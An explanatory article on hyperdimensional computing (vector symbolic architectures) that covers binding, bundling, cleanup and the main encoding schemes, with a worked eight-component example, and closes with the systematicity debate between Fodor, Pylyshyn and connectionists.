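# Hyperdimensional computing as a representation for world models and analogical reasoning

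## What is hyperdimensional computing, and what problem does it address?

Hyperdimensional computing is a way of representing and processing information with very long vectors, which are ordered lists of usually several hundred to about ten thousand numbers. Each symbol in a problem (a word, an object, a colour, a square on a board) gets its own vector, called a hypervector. A few arithmetic operations combine these into hypervectors of the same length that represent larger things, such as a sentence, a database record or a scene.

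Hyperdimensional computing, also called vector symbolic architectures, emerged around 1990 from two traditions in artificial intelligence. Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols by rules, while connectionism computes with networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as combining the strengths of the two. Symbols can be combined into indefinitely many expressions, but two symbols are either the same or different, with no degrees of similarity, and comparing two large expressions means going through both piece by piece. In a distributed representation, each object is a pattern over many units, so similar objects can have similar patterns, and one fast calculation compares them. However, early distributed representations lacked a good way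 to keep track of which items belong together.

### The binding problem

Suppose a system has one vector each for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", and stores the sentence "cats chase dogs" by adding the three component by component. Addition gives the same result in any order, so "dogs chase cats" gets the same vector. A reader can recover from the sum which words occurred in the sentence, but not who chased whom.

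Gayler pointed out in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2003) that the same thing happens in vision. A scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colors and shapes as a scene with a blue square and a red circle. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It affects groupings as well as order. Kleyko and colleagues give the example of a system that has to store "a with b" and "b with c" at once. It activates the patterns for a, b and c, and its state is then the same as if it had been given a with c, and b alone.

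The linguist Ray Jackendoff argued that this problem is enormous in language, compared with the case of two shapes and two colours. His example was the sentence "The little star's beside a big star". By Gayler's informal count, Jackendoff's diagram of its sounds, syntax, meaning and spatial layout contains about 130 elements and 160 relations between them. A listener combines these in the time it takes to hear the sentence, usually without having met that exact combination before. A scheme that needs long training for every new combination is therefore an implausible model of how people understand sentences.

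Connectionists could try to solve this problem by giving each combination its own unit, but then "abc", "abd" and "acd" would all need new units and new connections, and the number of combinations is unlimited. They could also reserve a separate group of units for each position in a structure. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, discusses NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English using seven groups of input units, one for each letter in a seven-letter window. The same letter in two different positions then activates two sets of units with none in common. Smolensky thought such fixed slots were hardly natural in a connectionist system, because they spread out the values but leave the positions tied to particular places in the network.

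A third proposal used timing, with units that belong together firing at the same time. Kleyko and colleagues doubt that this can handle structures nested several levels deep, and point out that a pattern in time cannot be stored directly in long-term memory. Hyperdimensional computing represents the pairing itself as a vector of the same length as the vectors for the paired items. This works because of a property of long random vectors.

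### Why long random vectors are nearly unrelated

The similarity between two hypervectors is a number, most often their dot product or cosine. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching components. For (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), the products are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the dot product is 0. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' geometric lengths, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1. Vectors at right angles, or orthogonal vectors, have a cosine of 0 and are considered unrelated in this field. If each vector has D components, all +1 or −1, its geometric length is √D. The cosine is then the dot product divided by D, which equals the share of positions where the two vectors agree minus the share where they disagree.

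If a fair coin toss sets each component of two such vectors, each of the D products is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The products are independent, so their variances add, and the dot product has mean 0 and standard deviation √D. Dividing by D gives a cosine with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. With four components, the standard deviation is 0.5, so random vectors often resemble each other by chance. It falls to 0.1 with 100 components and 0.01 with 10,000. At 10,000 components, about 997 random pairs in 1,000 have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

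*Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009), the tutorial that gave the field one of its names, describes the same fact in bits. Two random strings of 10,000 bits differ in 5,000 places on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Less than a millionth of all possible strings differ from a given string in fewer than 4,760 places. Mathematicians call the general phenomenon concentration of measure.

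Hyperdimensional computing makes new symbols easy to add. A space of 10,000 dimensions has only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Kanerva notes that we would run out of time before we ran out of vectors. A designer can therefore add a symbol by drawing another random vector, without lengthening the existing vectors or checking the new one against them.

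The wide spacing also makes hypervectors tolerant of damage. Flipping a random third of the bits in a 10,000-bit vector produces a damaged copy that differs from the original in about 3,333 places, but from any unrelated vector in about 5,000. Kanerva also works through a harder case, in which the system holds a second vector deliberately placed only 2,500 bits from the original. The damaged copy is on average about 4,166 bits from this neighbour, still some 17 standard deviations further than it is from the original, so the system is very unlikely to confuse the two vectors.

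Random vectors suit unrelated symbols but work poorly for numbers, since a random vector for 7 would be no closer to the vector for 8 than to the one for 500. When the items being represented are related, designers have to build that similarity into the vectors.

### Roles, fillers and the work of the operations

A role is a position in a structure, and a filler is whatever occupies it. For example, a small record describing one dog might have two roles, species and size, with the fillers "dog" and "large". Each role and filler gets a random hypervector, which is stored alongside the symbol it stands for in a list called the codebook. (Much of the literature calls this "item memory" or "clean-up memory".) The codebook would normally hold other possible fillers too, such as "cat" and "small".

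Hyperdimensional computing can represent a record of a large dog as a single hypervector. Binding combines the hypervectors for species and "dog" into one that represents the pair, for example by multiplying them component by component. In most schemes, the result resembles neither of the original hypervectors. Binding also joins size to "large". Bundling then adds the two bound pairs, and the sum, which stays similar to each pair, is the record.

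To find out how big the dog is, a program unbinds the record with the hypervector for size. The size pair gives back "large", while the species pair becomes a meaningless vector, called crosstalk, that is mixed in with the answer. The program then removes the crosstalk through cleanup, in which it compares the noisy result with every entry in the codebook and keeps the most similar one. With 10,000 components of +1 and −1, the noisy result has a cosine of about 0.71 with "large" and 0, give or take 0.01, with "small", "cat" and the other entries. Longer records produce more crosstalk, which limits how much one vector can hold.

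The leftover counts as noise only because it resembles nothing in the codebook. Kleyko and colleagues note that if someone had stored that same vector as a meaningful item, the system would treat it as a signal. Successful recall therefore depends on the codebook's contents as well as on the record.

Binding each word to its role gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" different vectors. With the roles chaser, action and chased, "cats chase dogs" is the bundle of chaser bound to "cats", action bound to "chase" and chased bound to "dogs". "Dogs chase cats" shares only the action pair with it, so the cosine between the two sentences drops from 1 to about one third. Some remaining similarity seems right for two sentences about chasing.

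An ordinary database also has roles and fillers, but a program identifies a number as an age by its position in the record. Kanerva stresses that in a hypervector the role is itself a vector and every field is spread over all the components, so no particular group of components holds the size of the dog. Adding a field means adding one more bound pair to the sum, and if some components fail, all the fields get slightly noisier.

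*Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) describes a version of the programming language Lisp built out of such vectors. It defines a vector symbolic architecture more formally as an algebra, that is, a vector space with a product. The product of two vectors must lie in the same space. Multiplication must have an approximate inverse which, given the product and one of the two vectors, yields something correlated with the other. The architecture also needs a convention for choosing the vectors that stand for basic symbols. The paper adds that some working schemes relax these conditions, including Kanerva's, which uses strings of bits.

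### Where the approach came from

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionist models were inadequate because they could not represent structure. Smolensky's paper began as a reply. It binds a filler to a role with the tensor product, a table of every component of the filler multiplied by every component of the role, and adds up the tables for the different pairs. The parts can be recovered with complete accuracy as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity. But the tables grow quickly. A filler and a role of 1,000 components each make a table of a million numbers, and binding that table to another role of the same size makes a table of a billion.

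In the same 1990 journal issue, Geoffrey Hinton asked for "reduced descriptions", which would compress a whole into a vector no longer than the vector for one of its parts and still allow the parts to be recovered. Hinton gave no concrete method, but Plate supplied one in *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1991). It uses circular convolution, a signal-processing operation that amounts to summing Smolensky's table along its diagonals to get back to the original number of components. Plate stores "Jane saw Spot" as the sum of a label for seeing, an agent role bound to Jane, and an object role bound to Spot. The sum has as many components as the vector for Spot, so a whole statement such as "Spot ran" can take Spot's place as the thing seen.

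Compression loses information, so this scheme needs a cleanup memory, which Smolensky's can do without. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995), the longer journal version, explains that one vector can contain several others of the same length because it stores them with very poor fidelity, well enough for a system to recognise them but not to reconstruct them accurately.

Other schemes appeared over the same decade, several of them independently. Kanerva developed a binary version, the spatter code, and showed in *Fully Distributed Representation* (1997) how to encode a conventional record as one long random string of bits without separate fields, and how to recover the original fields from it. *Multiplicative Binding, Representation Operators & Analogy* (Gayler, 1998) introduced the multiply-add-permute (MAP) scheme, which binds vectors by multiplying their components, bundles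 them by adding their components, and has a third operation that shuffles the order of components. In Ukraine, Ernst Kussul, Dmitri Rachkovskij and others worked with sparse vectors, in which nearly all components are zero. Kleyko and colleagues attribute the variety to groups starting from different mathematics and different ideas about the brain, and consider it a mistake to search this history for a single best scheme.

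The two names came later. Gayler coined "vector symbolic architectures" in 2003 for the whole family, in which each architecture has its own kind of vector and its own operations. Kanerva introduced "hyperdimensional computing" in 2009 to reflect his view that the useful properties come from the very high dimension and hardly depend on whether the components are bits, real numbers or complex numbers. Many papers now use both names, including *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (Du, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). That paper is about hardware, which accounts for much of the recent interest. Because the vectors tolerate errors, the computations can run on cheap or unreliable circuits, and since most of the operations treat each component separately, a chip can process many components at once.

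### World models and analogical reasoning

A world model is an internal representation of the state of an environment and of how actions change it. Suppose a household robot has to represent a cup on a table and a plate on a shelf. A plain sum of cup, table, plate and shelf would be the same if the cup were on the shelf and the plate on the table, so no prediction made from that sum alone can be right for both arrangements. If the state pairs each object with its place, moving the cup changes the cup's pair and should leave the plate's pair as it was. Knowledge about actions also has parts, and Kleyko and colleagues mention one way to encode it, by binding together a context, an action and a result.

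Analogical reasoning uses a correspondence between two structures to infer something about one from the other. Kanerva's example is the question "What is the dollar of Mexico?" The answer is the peso, because it has the same role in Mexico as the dollar has in the United States. A list of things associated with Mexico would contain the peso, but also the capital and the president, and nothing in the list would show which item was the currency. Kanerva describes analogy as substituting one set of particulars for another within a framework of roles. Gayler likewise took analogical inference to depend on systematic substitution in structures made of parts. Moving the cup is the same kind of substitution, with "shelf" replacing "table" in one bound pair and the rest of the scene unchanged.

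## How are symbols bound, ordered and nested in vectors of fixed length?

Moving the cup in the household scene means replacing one bound pair in a sum with another. How well that works depends on the binding operation. Nearly all schemes bundle by some form of addition, but they bind in very different ways. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) compared eleven implementations in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*. Following Plate, they require binding to have an inverse and to give a result unlike its inputs. Similar inputs should also give similar bound vectors.

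Below, a ∘ b means "a bound to b" in whichever scheme is under discussion. Kleyko and colleagues explain that in most schemes the similarity of two bound pairs is roughly the product of the similarities of their members. If the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine of 0.8, then species ∘ dog and species ∘ wolf also have a cosine of about 0.8. If the two roles also differ and have a cosine of 0.5, the cosine of the bound pairs drops to about 0.4. Binding also distributes over addition, so a ∘ (b + c) equals a ∘ b + a ∘ c, which is why a program can unbind a whole record in one operation without first separating its pairs.

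### From the outer product to a fixed length

Smolensky's tensor product representation (TPR) binds a filler a to a role b by taking their outer product, a table whose entry in row j and column k is Tⱼₖ = aⱼbₖ. Two vectors of D components therefore give D² entries. For a = (2, 1, 3) and b = (1, 4, 2), the rows are (2, 8, 4), (1, 4, 2) and (3, 12, 6). Each further level of nesting multiplies the size by D. Plate mentions that Smolensky suggested a hard limit on depth, for example four levels, to keep the size manageable.

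To unbind, a program multiplies each row by the role, component by component, and adds up the results. Row j gives Σₖ aⱼbₖbₖ, which is aⱼ times the sum of the squares of b's components. If b has a geometric length of 1, that sum is 1 and the program recovers the filler exactly. Other pairs in the same table contribute nothing if their roles are at right angles to b. If the roles are only linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, exact recovery is still possible. The program inverts the matrix whose columns are the roles and unbinds with the rows of the inverse, because each row has a dot product of 1 with its own role and 0 with every other role.

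No fixed-length scheme can recover several arbitrary fillers exactly. Ten fillers of D components each contain 10D unknown numbers, but a vector of D components gives only D equations for them. The outer-product table gives D² equations, which is enough for up to D pairs. The fixed-length schemes therefore depend on cleanup.

Plate's holographic reduced representations (HRR) shrink the table with circular convolution: cⱼ = Σₖ bₖaⱼ₋ₖ. The subscripts run from 0 to D − 1 and wrap around, so −1 means D − 1. This sums the table along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. In the example, the three diagonals give 2 + 2 + 12 = 16, 8 + 1 + 6 = 15 and 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so the bound vector is (16, 15, 11). Unbinding uses circular correlation: aⱼ ≈ Σₖ bₖcₖ₊ⱼ.

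Plate shows why correlation approximately undoes convolution by substituting one formula into the other. D of the resulting terms are aⱼ times a squared component of b, and the other D(D − 1) contain two different components of b. HRR draws its components at random with mean 0 and variance 1/D, so the squares add up to about 1 and the first group of terms returns aⱼ. Each remaining term has mean 0 and variance 1/D³, which gives them a combined variance of just under 1/D, about the same as the variance of aⱼ. Decoding even a single pair therefore returns a roughly equal mixture of signal and noise, with a cosine of about 0.71 to the original filler.

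In HRR, almost every vector has an exact inverse, but it often works worse in practice than correlation. The Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a set of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, and convolution multiplies the matching waves of two vectors. The exact inverse divides by the amplitudes, so it magnifies noise in waves with small amplitudes. Correlation avoids this division and works better on bundles. The two inverses are the same for vectors whose amplitudes are all 1, which Plate calls unitary.

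### Angles, signs, bits and blocks

Fourier holographic reduced representations (FHRR), Plate's other scheme, stay in the wave form throughout and fix every amplitude at 1, so each component is a complex number defined by its angle alone. Binding multiplies matching components, which adds their angles, so 50° bound to 320° gives 370°, or 10°. Unbinding subtracts the 320° and returns exactly 50°. Bundling adds the complex numbers and usually keeps only the angle of each sum. The similarity of two vectors is the average cosine of the differences between their matching angles.

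The multiply-add-permute scheme (MAP) binds two vectors by keeping only the main diagonal of their outer-product table, cⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. Its components are usually +1 or −1, which both square to 1, so multiplying by the same vector again undoes the binding. Kanerva's binary spatter codes use bits and the exclusive-or operation (XOR), which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. If +1 stands for 0 and −1 for 1, XOR becomes multiplication, so the two schemes use the same binding operation. Both are special cases of FHRR in which the only angles are 0° and 180°.

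*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) analyses two variants of MAP that treat sums differently. MAP-I keeps the sums as integers, while MAP-B rounds every component of a bundle back to +1 or −1, with a coin toss for zeros. Rounding saves memory but discards the size of each majority. It also makes the result depend slightly on how the additions are grouped, because rounding a + b before adding c gives c more weight than rounding only the sum of all three.

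Sparse block codes divide a vector into equal blocks, with a single 1 in each block and zeros everywhere else. Binding two vectors adds the positions of their 1s block by block, wrapping around at the end of each block. In blocks of ten, position 7 bound to position 5 gives 12, which wraps to 2. Kleyko and colleagues point out that each block is in effect an angle with a limited number of possible values. Sparse block codes therefore do roughly what FHRR does, but with vectors that are mostly zeros.

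| Scheme | Components | Binding | Unbinding with b | Recovers a single pair exactly? | Size of result | Same in either order? | Vector its own inverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | real numbers | Tⱼₖ = aⱼbₖ | Σₖ Tⱼₖbₖ | yes | D² | no | no |
| HRR | real numbers | cⱼ = Σₖ bₖaⱼ₋ₖ | Σₖ bₖcₖ₊ⱼ | approximately | D | yes | no |
| FHRR | angles | add angles | subtract angles | yes | D | yes | no |
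| MAP | +1 and −1 | cⱼ = aⱼbⱼ | bⱼcⱼ | yes | D | yes | yes |
| Binary spatter codes | bits | cⱼ = aⱼ XOR bⱼ | bⱼ XOR cⱼ | yes | D | yes | yes |
| Sparse block codes | one 1 per block | add positions in each block | subtract positions | yes | D | yes | no |

### A worked example with eight components

The record of a large dog from the previous section fits on a page if the vectors are very short. Suppose that a MAP codebook contains these six entries:

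| Symbol | Vector |
|---|---|
| species | (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1) |
| size | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1) |
| dog | (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) |
| large | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1) |
| cat | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1) |
| small | (−1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |

Multiplying component by component gives the two bound pairs:

- species ∘ dog = (−1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1)
- size ∘ large = (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

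Their sum, (0, −2, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0, 0), is the record.

To find the size, the program multiplies the record by the vector for size and gets (0, −2, −2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0), which isn't in the codebook. By the distributive rule, this result equals size ∘ size ∘ large plus size ∘ species ∘ dog. In the first term, the two copies of size cancel and leave the vector for "large". The second term is noise, (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1).

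Cleanup takes the dot product of the noisy vector with each filler in the codebook. "Large" scores 10, "cat" 6, "small" 2 and "dog" −2, so the program returns "large". Of the 10 points for "large", 8 come from its match with itself and 2 from a chance overlap with the noise. All 6 points for "cat" come from chance overlaps, 2 with "large" and 4 with the noise. Querying the species instead gives (0, 2, 2, 2, 2, −2, 0, 0), for which "dog" scores 10 and no other filler scores more than 2.

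Eight components are too few to be reliable, and MAP-B would sometimes get this example wrong. It rounds each of the three zeros in the record to +1 or −1 at random. If the seventh and eighth components both become +1, which happens one time in four, "cat" scores higher than "large". Such errors become rare in longer vectors. For unrounded records with two pairs, the right filler scores D on average, while the typical error in a wrong filler's score is √(2D). These values are only 8 and 4 here, but the gap widens as D grows.

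### How vectors represent order

Binding gives the same result in either order in all the fixed-length schemes in the table, so a plain product of letter vectors would be identical for "dog" and "god". The usual remedy is a permutation, written ρ, which rearranges the components of a vector in a fixed way. The simplest permutation is a rotation, which moves every component one place along and the last to the front. Rotating "large" from the worked example gives (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1), which has a dot product of 0 with the original.

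Long random vectors behave in nearly the same way, because each term in that dot product multiplies two separate coin tosses. The rotated copies reuse the same tosses, so the terms aren't all independent, and Clarkson and colleagues had to account for this in their proofs. They showed that a random vector and its successive rotations are all nearly orthogonal to one another with high probability, provided there are not too many rotations.

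One way to encode a word is to permute each letter's vector according to its position and add the results. "Good" becomes g + ρ(o) + ρ²(o) + ρ³(d), where ρ² means applying the permutation twice. To read the third letter, a program applies the inverse permutation twice and cleans up the result. "Good" and "goad" agree in three of their four positions, so their vectors have a cosine of about 0.75. If positions count back from the end, appending a letter takes one permutation of the whole vector and one addition, however long the sequence already is.

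Du and colleagues bind the permuted letters instead of adding them, so "good" becomes g ∘ ρ(o) ∘ ρ²(o) ∘ ρ³(d). The vectors for "good" and "goad" are then nearly unrelated, as counting exact sequences requires. In MAP, the permutation matters even for a single word, because without it the two o's would cancel and "good" would have the same vector as "gd".

Adding permuted letters fails to capture the similarity between words that share letters in different positions. "Table" and "stable" share five letters but none in the same position, so their vectors have a cosine close to 0. Kleyko and colleagues describe several repairs. A partial permutation moves only some of the components, so a letter's vector in one position keeps some similarity to its vector in the next. Neighbouring positions can also be given similar position vectors. A simpler option is to add an unordered bundle of the letters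 to the ordered one, so that words with the same letters resemble each other wherever the letters occur.

Schemes in which a vector is not its own inverse can represent order by repeated binding. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) uses this for lists in HRR. ONE is a random vector, TWO is ONE ∘ ONE, THREE is TWO ∘ ONE, and so on. The list is the sum of its items, each bound to its number. Unbinding THREE gives the third item, and unbinding an item gives its position. Plate warns that the geometric length of such repeated products can grow exponentially, which unitary vectors prevent. The method also works with fractional powers, which are useful for positions in space. It fails in MAP, where ONE ∘ ONE is a vector of ones, so THREE would be identical to ONE.

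Older models of human memory stored a sequence by linking each item to the next, without using positions. They encoded the sequence a, b, c as a weighted sum of the single items and the linked pairs a ∘ b and b ∘ c, and recalled it by following the links. This fails when an item occurs twice, because it then has two successors. Plate describes a version that can handle repeats by using the whole preceding sequence as the cue. It encodes the same sequence as a + a ∘ b + a ∘ b ∘ c.

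Plate also builds a stack, a list that a program reads and changes only at the top. To push an item x onto a stack s, the program computes x + p ∘ s, where p is a fixed vector. Cleaning up the result gives the top item. To pop the top item, the program subtracts it and unbinds p. In HRR, unbinding p only approximately restores s, so repeated pushing and popping gradually degrades the items lower in the stack. One solution is to use a unitary p. The other is chunking, which breaks a long sequence into short ones and gives each its own codebook entry. An eight-letter sequence might become three chunks, with a top-level vector that lists only the chunks.

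### Trees, graphs and cleanup between levels

A chunk inside a sequence is already a small tree. Plate encodes a deeper structure, the sentence "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", in the same way as "Jane saw Spot", binding the entire vector for "Mark ate the fish" to the effect role of an outer vector for causing. Since binding distributes over addition, the outer vector contains the term effect ∘ eater ∘ Mark, where eater is Mark's role in the inner sentence.

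A program can find out who ate by unbinding the effect and eater roles together, or by unbinding effect, cleaning up the result, and then unbinding eater. Plate tried both on one small simulated example with 512-component vectors. Unbinding both roles at once gave a similarity of 0.27 with Mark, the right answer, only slightly above the 0.23 with Paul, another person in the codebook. In the slower method, the first step found the inner sentence with a similarity of 0.63, against 0.46 for the runner-up, "John ate". Unbinding eater from the clean copy of the inner sentence then gave 0.62 for Mark and 0.47 for John. The runners-up scored highly partly because Plate built the vectors for people from shared features.

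Noise accumulates with depth because each unbinding lowers the cosine between the result and the right filler. Suppose each record has geometric length 1 and holds k pairs with fillers of equal length. Even if binding is exact, unbinding a role gives a vector with a cosine of about 1/√k to the right filler. If that filler is another record, unbinding again multiplies the cosine by another 1/√k. With five pairs per record, the cosine is 0.45 after one level, 0.2 after two and 0.09 after three, while the chance similarities of wrong answers stay the same size. Cleanup after each level replaces the noisy vector with a perfect copy, so the next unbinding again gives a cosine of 0.45.

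This only works if the codebook contains the inner records as well as the words. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* describes the version of Lisp built from hypervectors, which stores both members of a pair in the cleanup memory whenever it builds one. Lisp builds everything from ordered pairs, and the paper encodes a pair of a and b as L ∘ a + R ∘ b + φ, scaled to geometric length 1. L and R are fixed vectors for left and right, and φ marks the result as a pair rather than a basic symbol. The list (a b c) is a pair of a and the rest of the list, so the program reaches c by going right, right and left, with a cleanup at every step. Pairs of pairs can encode any binary tree in the same way.

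An earlier proposal by Kanerva encoded the pair as a + ρ(b) and found a by cleaning up the pair directly. The Lisp paper explains that this fails for nested lists because, once a list has its own entry in the cleanup memory, the list is its own closest match, so cleanup returns the whole list instead of its first element. Marking both halves with L and R avoids the problem, but if the cleanup memory is a simple lookup table, searching it takes longer as the running program adds entries.

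Commutative binding also makes nested roles ambiguous. Binding two roles gives the same vector in either order, so the agent of the object has the same vector as the object of the agent. Plate removes most of this ambiguity by giving different frames their own roles, such as one agent role for causing and another for eating. Some remains when two instances of a frame occur inside a third instance of the same frame, and Plate left open whether that matters in practice. Permuting the two inputs differently before binding them makes the result depend on their order.

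This problem is worse in MAP and binary spatter codes, because a role that occurs twice on a path cancels itself out. The object of the object would appear in the outer record with no role, as if it had been added directly. Applying a permutation at each level of nesting prevents the cancellation.

Binding and bundling are enough to encode a graph. Each node gets a random vector, each connection is the two node vectors bound together, and the graph is the sum of its connections. A triangle with corners a, b and c is a ∘ b + b ∘ c + a ∘ c. Unbinding a in MAP gives b + c + a ∘ b ∘ c, which is a's two neighbours plus noise. Permuting one end of each connection, as in a ∘ ρ(b), gives it a direction, and binding in a third vector gives it a label. For two graphs with the same number of connections, the cosine between their vectors is roughly the share of connections they have in common. This comparison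 only works if both graphs use the same vectors for the same nodes; otherwise, even identically shaped graphs look unrelated.

### Choosing a scheme

Schlegel and colleagues' taxonomy of binding operations first separates one sparse scheme, context-dependent thinning, from all the others. Thinning merges two sparse vectors by keeping every 1 that occurs in either, then deletes some of the 1s in a way that depends on the combination. The result still resembles both inputs, so a program can recover them by searching the codebook, without unbinding. However, the program has to track how many levels of binding it has gone through and search level by level.

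All the other operations give a result unlike their inputs. The taxonomy sorts these by whether the same operation also unbinds, and by whether unbinding a single pair is exact:

| | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Binding also unbinds | MAP with +1 and −1, binary spatter codes | MAP with real numbers from −1 to 1 |
| Separate unbinding operation | FHRR, two sparse schemes that shift positions, one scheme that binds with matrices | HRR, another scheme that binds with matrices |

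Whether MAP-I unbinds exactly or approximately depends on the vector used to unbind. A basic vector of +1 and −1 is exactly its own inverse, but a bundle with components such as 0 and 2 is not. Approximate unbinding matters most in long chains. Schlegel and colleagues bound a vector of 1,024 components to as many as 40 random vectors in succession and then unbound them all. Exact schemes would return the original vector. Among those in the approximate column, the matrix-based scheme preserved the most similarity to the original, followed by HRR and then real-valued MAP.

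Self-inverse binding is convenient for analogies because one bound vector can hold a mapping that works in both directions. MAP and binary spatter codes also bind quickly, in a number of steps proportional to D, while HRR needs about D log D steps and general matrix binding needs D². With 10,000 components, that is roughly 10,000, 130,000 and 100 million steps.

FHRR is the strongest general choice in this comparison. Its binding is exact and needs only component-wise operations, and it stored the most bound pairs for a given number of components. However, Schlegel and colleagues counted components, not memory, and each FHRR component is an angle, which takes more bits than a sign. FHRR and the two matrix-based schemes also needed the fewest components to recognise with high accuracy which of 21 languages a text was in. The program permuted and bound the letters in each run of three, added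 up all the runs in the training text for each language, and compared a new text with the 21 sums. The task was reduced to 1,000 training sentences and 100 test sentences per language.

The choice among dense schemes mattered less on a robotics task, in which a program had to recognise places from camera images taken at different times of day or in different seasons. The program bound each image in a short sequence to its position, then added the results. Most schemes performed almost as well as a standard method that compares the images one by one. The sparse schemes did worse on several datasets, but this is weak evidence about sparse binding itself, because converting the image data into sparse vectors had already lowered their scores by about 22 percent on average. Sparse vectors may still suit hardware that can skip the zeros.

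Smolensky's outer product remains the better choice when structures are shallow and recovery has to be exact. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* treats the choice among fixed-length schemes as mostly a matter of preference and computational convenience. That is reasonable for a program that cleans up after every step and can add permutations where it needs them, but less so when vectors have few components or the program has to unbind a long chain without cleanup between steps. Kleyko and colleagues suggest choosing a scheme to suit the hardware, since designers can express the same algorithm in several schemes.

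## Do bound vectors have the structure that critics said neural networks lack?

No section of the record is the vector for "large", so a program that looks up the dog's size has to unbind the record and clean up the result to get "large". Whether such a record has parts at all became the main issue in a long dispute. It began in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks could not explain human thought unless they copied the design of a symbol system.

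### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn defended what they called the classical view of the mind, which holds that complex thoughts are made of constituents, parts that are themselves representations. On this view, the meaning of a thought depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged, and mental processes respond to that arrangement.

The critics' example is a machine that writes P on its tape whenever it finds an expression of the form P&Q. The same rule covers "A&B" and expressions in which P and Q are long formulas. They contrast this machine with a network in which one node stands for A&B and another for A, and exciting the first excites the second. The first node does not contain the second, even though its label contains an "A". Spreading each node over many units would not help, since the individual units still wouldn't represent A or B.

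Their case against connectionism has three premises:

1. Thought is productive and systematic. People can think indefinitely many thoughts, and anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones.
2. The only good explanation is that thoughts have constituents that people can recombine, and that mental processes respond to how the constituents fit together.
3. A neural network either lacks such constituents and cannot explain these abilities, or has them and is just one way of building a classical symbol system.

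Productivity was the more contested half of the first premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that adding tape to a classical machine gives it more memory without changing its program, while adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore its computation. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that unlimited capacity is essential to human thought. They pointed to sentences that people struggle to follow, like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other nested sentences are easy, such as one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, but they agreed to set productivity aside.

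English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". This is an example of systematicity, which requires no claim about unlimited capacity. Someone who memorised a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected that animals don't either, so that no animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never learn the reverse. Tetzlaff (2006) later argued in *Bee-ing There* that even honeybee navigation is systematic. In *Systematicity*, Phillips and Halford presented psychological data that support generalisation based purely on structure in humans. In their simulations, networks based on tensor products matched these data, but two common kinds of network did not.

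### Can a filler inside a sum cause anything?

Smolensky tried to answer the third premise with the tensor product representation (TPR), which was meant to have structure without being a classical symbol system. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini (1996) defends this reply using the sentence "Jack loves Jill". A network that can build its vector from three fillers (Jack, loving and Jill) and three roles (subject, verb and object) can also build "Jill loves Jack", "Jack loves Jack" and "Jill loves Jill".

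Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published in 1990) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that the components of such a sum are not real constituents. Anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" also writes the word "Jack", but a network that holds the summed vector does not also hold the vector for Jack, except by accident. They concluded that the fillers cannot cause anything, because only the activities of the units are present. They also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition, since it equals the sum of infinitely many different sets of vectors.

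Unbinding is a fair test of the causal objection because a network can physically carry it out. If the three roles are orthogonal and have length 1, unbinding the subject role from the table for "Jack loves Jill" returns Jack exactly. Adding (Bill − Jack) ⊗ subject to the table changes that answer to Bill and leaves the answers for the verb and object the same. The filler therefore makes a specific difference to what the network does, even though no group of units holds it until unbinding produces it. This makes the filler a cause on the usual view, which is that a cause is something that changes an outcome when someone changes it.

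A network can also respond to structure without extracting any filler. Let s, v and o be the subject, verb and object roles, written as columns. Multiplying the table on the right by the fixed matrix soᵀ + osᵀ + vvᵀ turns Jack ⊗ s into Jack ⊗ o and Jill ⊗ o into Jill ⊗ s, which converts "Jack loves Jill" into "Jill loves Jack". The same matrix works for any other pair of names. Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for P&Q is simpler, since unbinding the role of the first conjunct returns P, whether P is a single symbol or a long formula.

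Fodor and McLaughlin are right that the format differs from a written sentence, because a process without the role vectors cannot find the fillers. In a fixed-length scheme, for example, comparing the whole sentence vector with the codebook entry for Jack gives a cosine near 0. The objection about unique decomposition is weaker. Guarini points out that someone could also cut the written sentence into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and that a classical machine avoids this only because it is designed to treat spaces in a particular way. Similarly, the role vectors in a tensor product network determine how to divide the sentence vector.

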